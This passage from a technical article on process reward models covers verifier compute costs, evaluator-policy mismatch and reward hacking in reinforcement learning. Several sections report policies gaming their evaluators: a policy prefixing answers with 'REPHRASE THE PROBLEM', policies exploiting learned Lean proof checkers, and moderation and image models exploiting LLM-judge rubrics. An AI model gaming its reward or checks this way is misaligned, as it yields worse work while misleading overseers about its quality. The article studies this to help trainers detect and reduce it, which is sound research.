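One-pass scoring took 2 percent of the operations and about 0.1 percent of the time that generation took. These ratios are unusually low because the verifier was much smaller than the generator and processed only the final write-up, not the long thinking text before it. A 32-billion-parameter PRM that processed everything would need about as many operations as the generator. A single written verification used over 50 percent more operations than writing the answer.

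Choosing the answer that the verifier scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8 percent accuracy, compared with 66.6 percent for a majority vote. Using the verifier's scores to weight the vote, by adding up the scores of all the answers that agreed, gave 68.8 percent.

Montgomery and colleagues then compared the methods at equal budgets. Combining the one-pass scores with a vote beat written verification below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations or, measured by time, below 22.5 minutes on the H100. Both limits are close to the compute and time needed to write 32 answers. At half that many operations or less, it was better to use the compute for more answers than for written verification. The combined method led by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. At larger budgets, additional answers helped less and written verification did better.

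Singhi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by comparing written verification with a plain majority vote. They used the same size of model to solve and to verify, so that the cost depends only on the amount of text:

cost = S × (1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of verifications per solution, and λ is the length of a verification divided by the length of a solution. The fine-tuned verifiers had λ = 2, so one solution with 32 verifications took as much compute as 65 solutions without any. The table gives the compute that written verification needed, relative to a majority vote at its best.

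| Model and problems | Compute to match the vote | Compute for a larger gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

These numbers depend on the verifier's skill. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning the verifier cut the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16. Written verification helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. Singhi and colleagues also found that, as the budget grows, the number of solutions should increase faster than the number of verifications per solution. By their fitted curves, the best use of ten times the budget is about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications of each.

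These crossover points apply when nobody knows the right answer. During training with an answer key, the outcome reward already identifies the correct responses, so the alternative to a step-level evaluator would be to use the compute for more responses or a longer run, not for a majority vote.

### The cost per training step

The timings above can be combined into a rough estimate of what each kind of evaluator would add to the 272-second GRPO training step.

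| Evaluator | Extra seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen 7B PRM, one pass | 20–60 | GPU time per response from Dughmi and colleagues |
| 7B judge, one written analysis per response | about 230 | 1.2 times the sampling time, from the H100 timings |
| 7B PRM, updated throughout training | 100–800 | the operation count and the PRIME measurement |
| 32B judge, analysis three times as long as the response | about 2,700 | model size and text length |

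The last row is for a judge like QwQ-32B, which wrote about three times as much text as the solutions it labelled (see the previous section). The estimate assumes that time is proportional to both model size and output length, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. A trainer could reduce this time by sending the judge only some of the responses.

On eight GPUs, each extra second per training step adds about one GPU-hour to a 432-step run. A frozen PRM would add 20 to 60 seconds per step, or about 20 to 60 GPU-hours in total, compared with the 3,840 GPU-hours that the *Athena* project used for its larger set of step labels. For a PRM of about the policy's size that scores in one pass, most of the compute therefore goes into producing the labels. A large judge that writes out its reasoning needs no training labels, but using it on every response could take ten times as much compute as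 the rest of the run.

The low estimate for the PRM also depends on keeping it frozen, which only works if its scores stay accurate as the policy changes.

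## Why would an evaluator trained on another policy misjudge this one?

A frozen PRM takes little compute to run, but it learned to score from other models' solutions. Its scores can be wrong for the current policy for three reasons. The policy may write prefixes unlike any in the PRM's training data. The PRM's training labels may record another model's chance of finishing the solution correctly. Training the policy on the PRM's scores also pushes it toward whatever the PRM overrates, which is reward hacking. The first two problems are forms of *evaluator-policy mismatch* and exist even without such training.

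### Unfamiliar prefixes

Suppose a PRM was trained on solutions that solve the pencil problem one operation at a time. After some training, the policy starts writing "6x + 18 = 60" instead. The equation is correct, but the PRM's training data contained few equations, so its score may be a poor indicator of whether the line is right.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a worst-case bound for this problem. They learn step rewards from solutions that one policy wrote, then use them to estimate the average total reward of a new policy. The bound on the error is proportional to

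√(C ÷ n)

Here n is the number of solutions, and C is the largest ratio of the new policy's probability of reaching a given prefix and writing a given next step to the old policy's. If the policies are identical, C is 1. If the new policy writes some step 100 times as often as the old one did, C is at least 100, so the bound is at least ten times as large, and bringing it back down takes at least 100 times as much data. If the old policy never wrote the step, the bound gives no guarantee. Neural networks often generalise better than the bound implies, but nothing ensures that they will.

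Training the evaluator alongside the policy doesn't entirely prevent misjudgments. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the critic in PPO, which is trained this way. Each problem has its own range of possible solutions, and the critic may see only eight or so responses to it, so it can still misjudge problems it hasn't seen.

### Another model's chance of success

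In the first section's example, the policy recovered from the faulty line "60 − 18 = 48" about 5 percent of the time. Suppose a stronger completer recovers 60 percent of the time. A PRM that learned the completer's success rates perfectly would score the line 0.60, which is correct for the completer but far too high for the policy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes cases where a correct step gets a low score because the completer goes wrong later.

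A PRM whose only input is the prefix gives the same score no matter which model will finish the solution, so it can't be accurate for both of two policies with different chances of success from that prefix. *$V_0$* (2026) makes this objection to using a fixed reward model to predict whether a policy will solve a problem, since a problem can be hard for a weak model and easy for a strong one.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two kinds of mismatch with a simple identity:

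score − policy's value = (score − completer's value) + (completer's value − policy's value)

If the PRM gives the faulty line 0.70, the total error of 0.65 consists of 0.10 from the PRM and 0.55 from the difference between the models. Taking absolute values and averaging over the prefixes that the current policy writes gives a bound:

average |score − policy's value| ≤ average |score − completer's value| + average |completer's value − policy's value|

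The two sides aren't always equal because the errors can partly cancel. If the PRM had scored the line at 0.50, its own error would still be 0.10, but the total error would fall to 0.45.

Unfamiliar prefixes increase the first term on the right. Low error on held-out solutions from the completer doesn't show that this term is small, because the term is an average over the current policy's prefixes. More labels from the same completer or a larger PRM can reduce the first term but not the second.

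Qiao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in a PRM for math problems with pictures. To isolate the first, they kept the model behind the labels the same and changed the problems. The PRM's errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. They then measured success rates with a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model, which finished each prefix 16 times. The PRM overestimated this model's success even on a familiar kind of problem, as expected from the second term.

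A weak completer causes the opposite error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, found that a PRM trained on a weak model's labels helped less when used to choose among a stronger model's solutions. They suggest that the PRM gave low scores to steps from which only the stronger model could finish the solution, but they didn't test this directly. This could easily happen during reinforcement learning too, because a completer that matched the policy at the start falls behind as the policy improves.

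The PRM's underestimates cause problems when they are much larger for some prefixes than for others. Underestimating every prefix by the same amount would do little harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

### Labels of logical correctness

A trainer can avoid the second term by labelling whether the reasoning is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Under this definition, "60 − 18 = 48" is an error whether or not the model that wrote it can recover, so the right label stays the same as the policy changes.

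The first term remains because the PRM must still generalize to new text. For example, a PRM trained on perfect labels for line-by-line arithmetic can still reject the correct equation "6x + 18 = 60".

The second term also disappears only if the trainer wants to measure correctness. A line can be correct but only restate the question, or begin a method that the policy can't finish. If the trainer wants to predict the policy's success, the difference between correctness and success replaces the difference between completer and policy.

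### When the ranking flips

Suppose a policy currently begins a solution with line A half the time and line B the other half. A weak completer succeeds 60 percent of the time from A and 20 percent from B. The current policy succeeds 70 percent of the time from A and 95 percent from B. Perhaps B sets up an equation that the policy has learned to solve but the completer usually gets wrong.

A PRM that reproduces the completer's success rates exactly makes no error of the first kind. The second term averages 0.425, because the gap is 0.10 for A and 0.75 for B. If the trainer uses the PRM's score as the reward for the opening line, A gets a reward of 0.60 and B gets 0.20. The mean is 0.40, so the advantages (before dividing by the standard deviation) are +0.20 for A and −0.20 for B, and training makes A more likely.

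Once the policy always writes A, its average reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.60, but its success rate has fallen from 82.5 to 70 percent, assuming it hasn't become better at finishing solutions. Always writing B would have raised the success rate to 95 percent.

Whether this happens depends on how the trainer credits the rest of the solution. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as an optimal process reward, while raw values can lead to a worse policy. We can apply this to the example by assuming that the completer also writes A and B equally often, which makes its value before the opening line 0.40. We treat everything after the opening line as one more step, which ends with a value of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

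A successful solution that begins with A earns +0.20 for the opening line and +0.40 for the rest. One that begins with B earns −0.20 and then +0.80. Both total 0.60, and every failed solution totals −0.40. The total is always the outcome reward minus 0.40, so the policy can raise it only by succeeding more often.

The table compares the average credit for each opening line under several schemes.

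| Credit for the opening line | A | B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.70 | 0.95 | B |
| Completer's value after this line | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |
| Completer's values, added up to the end | 1.30 | 1.15 | A |
| Change in completer's value, this line only | +0.20 | −0.20 | A |
| Changes in completer's value, added up to the end | +0.30 | +0.55 | B |

The last scheme favours the same lines as the outcome reward, so it is safe but can't add guidance beyond that reward, although it may make the updates less noisy. To add guidance, a trainer has to give each step extra credit for its own score, and then it matters which policy's chance of success the score measures.

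### The argument for a different prover

Setlur and colleagues argue that the score should usually measure the progress of a model other than the policy. They call this model the *prover* and combine its judgment with the outcome reward:

credit for a step = policy's chance of success after the step + w × change in the prover's chance of success

The weight w is a number that the trainer chooses.

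Using the policy as its own prover adds little. The outcome reward already reinforces steps that raise the policy's chance of success, so in expectation the added process reward changes only the size of the update. The process reward is also nearly zero on problems the policy almost never solves.

A different prover can help with problems the policy rarely solves. Suppose the policy succeeds 1 percent of the time after either of two opening lines, one correct and one wrong, so the outcome reward can't distinguish them. If a prover continuing from the same lines succeeds 50 percent of the time after the correct one and 5 percent after the wrong one, its scores favour the correct line, and the policy can learn to write that line before it can finish the problem.

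Setlur and colleagues set two conditions on the prover. Its advantages must vary enough between the steps the policy actually writes to tell them apart, and they must not conflict too strongly with the policy's own advantages.

The first condition rules out provers that are very weak or very strong, since one fails from almost every prefix and the other succeeds from almost every prefix. To get provers of different strengths, Setlur and colleagues let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For two lines from which the policy succeeds 10 and 30 percent of the time, the results are:

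| Attempts (K) | First line | Second line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| 32 | 97% | almost 100% | 3 points |

In a search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or 32. A prover of this kind can't reverse the policy's ranking of two lines, because its chance of success rises with the policy's. This is no longer guaranteed once the policy changes and the prover stays the same.

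The second condition is harder to apply because "too strongly" is vague. For a single choice, such as the opening line, it can be made precise. Under the idealised update that Setlur and colleagues analyse, the change in the policy's success rate is roughly proportional to

average of (policy's advantage)² + w × average of (policy's advantage × prover's advantage)

In the A and B example, the policy's advantages are −0.125 and +0.125, and the completer's are +0.20 and −0.20. The expression equals 0.0156 − 0.025w, which is negative once w exceeds 0.625. Setlur and colleagues used weights of 5.0 and 3.0 in their reinforcement learning experiments, so a prover that disagreed this much would have pushed the policy in the wrong direction.

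The completer in the example easily meets the first condition, since its success rates for the two lines are 40 points apart, compared with 25 for the policy. A different prover helps when it separates steps more clearly than the policy does and mostly agrees with the policy about which steps are better. If it reverses the order, it can do harm even when it separates the steps clearly.

The experiments suggest that this agreement can last long enough to be useful in training. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using frozen PRMs based on provers of the same two sizes. Both provers were weaker than the policy within a few updates, but the policies still finished more than 7 percent ahead of those trained on outcome rewards alone. The smaller prover worked best for both policies.

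This is good evidence that a PRM can remain useful after the policy has overtaken its prover. But the provers and the policies were all Gemma models fine-tuned on the same problem set, so they probably agreed more than unrelated models would. Setlur and colleagues didn't test a prover that changed with the policy, though they expected one to do better.

### How training finds the evaluator's mistakes

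The error bound averages over the prefixes that the policy writes now, but training changes what it writes. Suppose a fixed PRM correctly scores 99 percent of the policy's prefixes at 0.50 but scores the other 1 percent at 0.90 when their true value is 0.10. Its average error is 0.008. The overrated prefixes earn the highest reward, so training makes them more common. Once they make up half of what the policy writes, the average error is 0.40. The average score has risen from about 0.50 to 0.70, while the average true value has fallen from about 0.50 to 0.30.

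This worry is older than PRMs for language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) warned that a reward model may be inaccurate in situations unlike its training data and that an agent may exploit its errors. The paper includes a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

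Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. They then optimised responses against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many responses, the gain followed the formula

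gain in true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved from the starting policy's, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes log d.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a high score is partly luck. If a score is the true quality plus random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of any increase in the score is real. This slows progress but can't make the true score fall. The second explanation, to which they mainly attribute the fall, is that responses no longer resemble the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model still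 gives them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same explanation. Reward hacking therefore makes the problem of unfamiliar prefixes worse, because training selects for the ones with high scores.

A KL penalty may help less than its usual justification suggests. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

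Training the reward model on more comparisons lets the policy move further, but the gains are small. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling that divergence therefore means squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million. Both of these studies used reward models that score whole responses, so the exact formulas may not carry over to PRMs.

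Setlur and colleagues saw reward hacking when they scored each step by the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover can still solve a problem after the policy restates it, so this useless step earned a high score. In one example, the policy then claimed that there are 104,005 ways to choose a committee of four from 25 people (there are 12,650). Rewarding the change removes the incentive, because restating the problem leaves the prover's chance of success about the same.

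A policy can develop a habit like this without representing the evaluator. To test whether a model is deliberately seeking its grader's approval, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes changing what the model believes the grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

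## How much accuracy does an evaluator lose in practice?

The simplest test is to try an evaluator built for one policy or one set of problems on another. The new policy was not trained on the evaluator's scores, so any loss of accuracy comes mainly from unfamiliar input. During training, unfamiliar input and reward hacking can occur together, and researchers need some other way to find out which responses are correct.

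### New problems and new generators

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on 224 questions from American mathematics competitions and Advanced Placement exams in physics, calculus and chemistry, all newer than the models' pretraining data. When the PRM picked the best of 100 solutions, its pick was correct on 72.9 percent of the questions, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. Its lead over the vote was 11.6 points, compared with 8.6 on the MATH problems, where it had more solutions to choose from. This suggests that a PRM trained on plenty of human labels can handle new subjects. But the same kind of GPT-4-based generator wrote the solutions, so the test doesn't cover a change of policy.

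Zhang and colleagues changed the generator instead. They suggested that PRMs trained on a weak model's labels score a stronger model's steps too low. Each PRM's training solutions came from a single model, which also completed them to produce the labels. They used the PRM to pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, first from that model and then from a stronger one. The last column shows how much of the generator's error rate the PRM removed.

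| Source of the PRM's labels | Generator | One solution (%) | Best of 64 (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | the same model | 29.4 | 41.3 | 11.9 | 17% |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | the same model | 42.8 | 53.5 | 10.7 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2 | 70.4 | 4.2 | 12% |

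The PRMs still helped the stronger generators, but the gains were half as large or less. A stronger generator leaves fewer errors to remove, and the last column roughly adjusts for this. With this adjustment, the loss looks smaller on MATH. On the easier GSM8K problems, the Mistral-based PRM removed 52 percent of its own generator's errors but 21 percent of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's.

Even this comparison probably exaggerates the loss. The problems that a strong generator still gets wrong tend to be harder, and no PRM can help when all 64 solutions are wrong. A cleaner test would be to train a second PRM on the stronger generator's own labels and score the same solutions with both PRMs.

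An outcome reward model trained on the Mistral solutions provides clearer evidence of mismatch. When it chose among Mistral's solutions on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 84.2 to 88.1 percent as the number of solutions grew from 4 to 64. When it chose among solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which were not in its training data, accuracy fell from 88.8 to 88.1 percent, no better than taking a single solution.

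These tests aren't entirely free of reward hacking. Picking the highest of 64 scores favours overrated solutions, even though the generator never changes. Zhang and colleagues use the term for cases where accuracy stops rising or falls as the number of solutions grows. But this also happened with familiar generators, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the evaluator and the generator are mismatched. (With strong reasoning models, PRMs can even lose to a majority vote.)

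### A learned substitute for a proof checker

The best measurements of drift during training come from formal proofs, where an exact verifier can later determine which responses were correct. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter policy to write proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts or rejects each proof by rule.

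The checker was accurate but slow. Each training step produced eight proofs for each of 128 theorems, and 64 parallel Lean workers needed about 420 seconds to check all 1,024, or 40 percent of the 1,050-second step. The slowest proofs determined how long checking took, so increasing the number of workers from 64 to 96 in a separate test raised the speed by less than 1 percent.

Lean also timed out on 3.5 percent of the proofs in one sample, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. When Milikic and colleagues raised the limit to ten minutes for those proofs, Lean finished checking most of them, and 58 percent of the ones it finished were valid. A time limit can therefore keep even an exact verifier from rewarding a valid proof.

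They trained evaluators to predict Lean's verdict from its output on 4.84 million proof attempts:

- ModernBERT, a small model with 395 million parameters, reads the proof and outputs a probability that it is valid.
- The one-token classifier, an 8-billion-parameter model, reads the proof and answers "true" or "false".
- The two-stage evaluator sends whatever the one-token classifier accepts to a 4-billion-parameter model. That model copies out the proof and inserts the intermediate states and error messages it expects from Lean. A proof passes only if both models accept it.

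During training, Lean and the evaluator start on the same batch at the same time. The two-stage evaluator takes about 90 seconds, by which time Lean has checked about 43 percent of the proofs. The trainer keeps Lean's results for those proofs, uses the evaluator's predictions for the rest and cancels the unfinished checks. This shortens the training step to about 720 seconds.

### How far the evaluators drifted

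Milikic and colleagues kept each evaluator fixed and trained a separate policy with it. They then used Lean to check every proof from three of the training steps. The false-positive rate is the share of invalid proofs that the evaluator accepted.

| Evaluator | Accuracy at step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | False positives at step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 87.9% | 81.9% | 81.7% | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
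| One-token | 81.1% | 68.0% | 59.6% | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
| ModernBERT | 58.2% | 29.0% | 33.7% | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The two-stage evaluator's false-positive rate kept rising after step 125, although the evaluator seems to have stopped drifting if judged by accuracy alone. The false-positive rate is the better guide to whether the policy is finding evaluator errors it can exploit, because accuracy also depends on how many of the policy's proofs are valid.

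ModernBERT's numbers also reveal what happened to its policy. An evaluator that accepts everything is right exactly as often as the proofs are valid. More generally,

accuracy = v × t + (1 − v) × (1 − f)

where v is the share of proofs that are valid, t is the share of valid proofs that the evaluator accepts, and f is the false-positive rate. If ModernBERT accepted every valid proof (t = 1), the valid share was 52 percent at step 25, 29 percent at step 125 and 33 percent at step 250. The theorems differed from step to step, which could explain some of the change, but the policy seems to have become much worse at writing valid proofs while earning nearly full marks from ModernBERT. A fixed reward model in the Cooper project, which the next section covers, led to a similar collapse.

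### Unfamiliar proofs or reward hacking?

Milikic and colleagues also ran the evaluators on 68,932 proofs by three public provers, none of which had trained against the evaluators. The table compares those results with the accuracy lost during training.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on public provers | Accuracy at step 25 | Loss from step 25 to step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 87.8% | 87.9% | 6.0 points |
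| One-token | 83.1% | 81.1% | 13.1 points |
| ModernBERT | 58.6% | 58.2% | 29.2 points |

The evaluators were about as accurate on other provers' work as on the policy's own early work, but they lost much more accuracy over the next hundred steps of training. This suggests that reward hacking was the main cause of the loss, especially since false positives, which increase the policy's reward, rose sharply.

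The comparison is only approximate because the theorems were different and the evaluators' training data included proofs and problems from the project behind Goedel, one of the public provers. At least one evaluator is also sensitive to a change of prover. With a more lenient threshold than the one in the table, the one-token classifier's accuracy ranged from 81.9 percent on Goedel's proofs to 68.8 percent on those of another prover, Pythagoras. Part of that gap arose because Pythagoras wrote more invalid proofs, which a lenient classifier is more likely to misjudge.

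A policy trained only on whether Lean accepts its proofs would be a better control. Its proofs also change during training, but it isn't rewarded for exploiting a learned evaluator. If the two-stage evaluator lost 2 points of accuracy on that policy's proofs and 6 on proofs from the policy trained partly on the evaluator's scores, about 4 points would be due to reward hacking.

### What the drift did to the policy

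The next table shows the share of 488 competition-style theorems that each policy could prove after one pass through the training problems, about 170 steps. Lean checked each proof with a limit of 180 seconds.

| Source of rewards | Proved in one attempt (%) | Proved in 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 72.8 |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8 | 69.7 |
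| Lean and the two-stage evaluator | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| Two-stage evaluator alone | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Lean and the one-token classifier | 57.6 | 70.3 |
| Lean and ModernBERT | 48.4 | 63.1 |

The two-stage evaluator lost 6 points of accuracy, but the policy trained with it did about as well as the one trained on full Lean checks. A second run with a different seed reached 62.7 percent in one attempt. With the 13-second limit, Lean has the same 90 seconds per batch as the evaluator, so the learned predictions added about 2.4 points at equal speed.

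Lean's partial coverage probably explains why the drift did so little harm. If each evaluator's errors were spread evenly over the batch, about 10 percent of the rewards would have been wrong at step 125 with the two-stage evaluator, 19 percent with the one-token classifier, and 51 percent with ModernBERT. The real figures are probably higher, because proofs that take Lean a long time may also be harder to judge. Without any Lean verdicts, the two-stage evaluator's policy finished 3.2 points lower.

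The one-token classifier accepted more than half of the invalid proofs by step 125, yet the policy trained with it still ended 3.8 points above where it began. An evaluator can therefore be quite inaccurate and still useful, as long as exact rewards cover enough of the batch. But a trainer who had already run Lean's 13-second checks would have done better without the classifier.

### From whole proofs to steps

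These evaluators give one verdict per proof, so the exact percentages don't apply to PRMs, but the drift should go in the same direction because a policy can exploit a PRM's errors too. A PRM scores many steps in each response, which gives the policy more chances to find an error, and summing the scores can reward the same empty phrase several times. However, a trainer with an answer key can give every response an exact outcome reward, whereas more than half of the proofs in the Lean experiment received only a prediction.

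Predicting what is wrong with a proof also seems to be harder than recognising a valid one. The second model in the two-stage evaluator predicts Lean's messages line by line, and Milikic and colleagues compared its annotations with Lean's own for 2,004 proofs by the public provers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its annotations that were right with the share of Lean's that it reproduced, was 0.97 for valid proofs but only 0.62 for invalid ones. The model predicted no errors in 260 of the 1,002 invalid proofs. A trainer who used these annotations as step rewards would start with a much weaker evaluator than the 87.9 percent accuracy suggests, even before any drift.

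The drift would be difficult to measure for ordinary written mathematics. Lean can check a whole batch of proofs after training, but someone would have to relabel the steps of written solutions at each stage.

### When the learned evaluator pays for itself

Training the evaluators took about 740 GPU-hours. A policy run took about 400 GPU-hours with Lean's full checks and 270 with the two-stage evaluator. The number of runs needed to recover the cost is

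740 ÷ (400 − 270) ≈ 5.7

so the evaluators pay for themselves during the sixth run. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, training them cost about $1,500 and each run saves about $260.

This leaves out the work of producing the training data, which required Lean to check millions of proof attempts. Milikic and colleagues report averages of 0.18 and 1.2 seconds per proof for two other collections, each with 64 workers. At those rates, checking 4.84 million proofs would take between 10 and 67 days. A model running on GPUs also had to generate many of the attempts. Including this work moves the break-even point past the sixth run.

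Drift could push it back further, because the calculation assumes that the evaluators start every run as accurate as they started the first. That is reasonable when a laboratory compares training recipes from the same starting policy. If each run continues from the last one's policy, the evaluators start with errors that the policy has already learned to exploit, and retraining them from scratch would take nearly six times what one run saves. A laboratory with far more processors for Lean may also save less time per run.

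### The same judge with different rubrics

A policy can also learn to exploit an LLM judge. *AdaptEvo* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained models to moderate posts on a social platform by looking up the relevant rules, gathering evidence and choosing a label. A judge scored the process against a written rubric, and the outcome reward measured agreement with a human reviewer's label. The table compares the average rewards in the first and last 12 steps of three 60-step runs.

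| Judge | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.936 → 0.981 | 0.569 → 0.455 |
| Kimi-K3, simplified rubric | 0.914 → 0.975 | 0.615 → 0.464 |
| Kimi-K3, another rubric | 0.635 → 0.813 | 0.652 → 0.731 |

In the first two runs, the judge's reward rose while the policy's agreement with the human labels fell. In the third, both rose, even though the judge was the same model as in the second. A strong judge therefore doesn't always prevent the problem, and the rubric may matter at least as much.

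The two failing runs began with process rewards above 0.9, an early warning sign because it left the judge little room to distinguish good responses from bad ones. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses have the same outcome reward and process scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98. Their advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Even if the 0.01 difference is noise, the policy learns from it as strongly as if half the responses had failed completely.

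Wan and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with reward hacking but don't claim to have isolated reward hacking as the cause. The runs differed in their starting policies as well as their rubrics, and a weak judge could have missed bad responses even if the policy hadn't been optimised against it. The outcome reward is also imperfect. In a separate check, Kimi-K3 rated a third of the human labels in the training set as ambiguous or unsupported by the rules and evidence, so some of the lost agreement may not reflect worse decisions.

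Their later experiments show that a judge can supply most of the reward without such a collapse. With 80 percent of the reward from the judge and 20 percent from the human labels, the policy chose the exact label 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent after training on the labels alone and 53.9 percent before training. They also revised the rubric by looking for checks that nearly every response passed. The policy gained a further 2.8 points with the revised rubric, but it had also trained for longer, so it is unclear how much the revision helped.

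### A judge whose verdicts seemed to change

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with images in *When Rubrics Fail*. Their model edits a photograph so that a person appears to wear a different garment. In one version of the training, GPT-5-mini wrote a list of checks for each pair of photographs, then marked whether each generated image passed each check.

The judge failed 11 percent of the checks in the first five training steps and 14 percent over the next 14 steps. Its failure rate fell to 3 percent around step 40, then rose to 15 percent at step 60 and 19 percent by the end of the run. Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge was giving different verdicts on images of similar quality.

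But the images may also have become worse. In a separate evaluation with the larger GPT-5, the average weighted error count for this version rose from 5.06 at step 40 to about 5.6 at step 60. At least some of the extra failures could therefore have been judged correctly. The judge also wrote new checks for new photographs, so the test was changing.

The images themselves are better evidence of reward hacking. The model trained on these checks tended to blur fabric textures, perhaps because a smooth garment has fewer visible pattern errors. In one example, 19 of the 37 checks covered generic faults that none of the eight images had, so passing them raised every image's score without showing whether the sleeves or neckline were right.

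Ikezogwo and colleagues could separate the judge's drift from the model's by saving the images and checks from step 40 and having the judge mark them again at the end of the run. If the failure rate on those images rose from 3 to 19 percent, the judge's verdicts would have changed. If it stayed at 3 percent, the increase during the run would have come from the new images or checks.

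## Can the evaluator be kept up to date with the policy?

Retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest output is the obvious response to drift, but the Chinese company DeepSeek decided against it for its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company used no learned outcome or step reward models for mathematics, programming or logic, because it had found that policies hack such models in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. Programs checked the final answers instead. With rule-based rewards alone, the project's first model went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME.

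DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's decisions, gives two more reasons for dropping them: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. For requests with no checkable answer, DeepSeek still used learned reward models that score whole responses. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

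Retraining a PRM that learns from repeated completions requires new labels, and labelling a solution this way means generating about 35 times as much text as writing it. In the timings by Wu and colleagues, the policy took 196 seconds to write its responses for one training step, so labelling all of them with a completer of the same size would take nearly two hours. A practical method needs a source of fresh labels that requires less computation.

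### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an evaluator on final answers only and still get a reward for every token. They call it an *implicit PRM*. The evaluator is a language model that starts as a copy of the reference model. It doesn't write anything during scoring. It reads a response, and the reward depends on how probable it finds the text:

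reward of a response = β × log(evaluator's probability of the response ÷ reference model's probability of it)

The constant β sets the scale and was 0.05 in the experiments. Training converts the reward into a predicted chance that the answer is correct, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−reward), and adjusts the evaluator until the predictions fit the outcome labels.

At the start, the evaluator and the reference model assign the same probabilities, so every reward is 0 and every prediction is 50 percent. A prediction of 90 percent requires a reward of 2.2, which means the evaluator must assign the response e⁴⁴ times the probability that the reference model does. Over 600 tokens, this amounts to raising each token's probability by about 8 percent.

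A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token has its own share of the reward:

reward of a token = β × log(evaluator's probability for the token ÷ reference model's probability for it)

Adding up the tokens in a line gives a reward for the line, although nobody labelled it.

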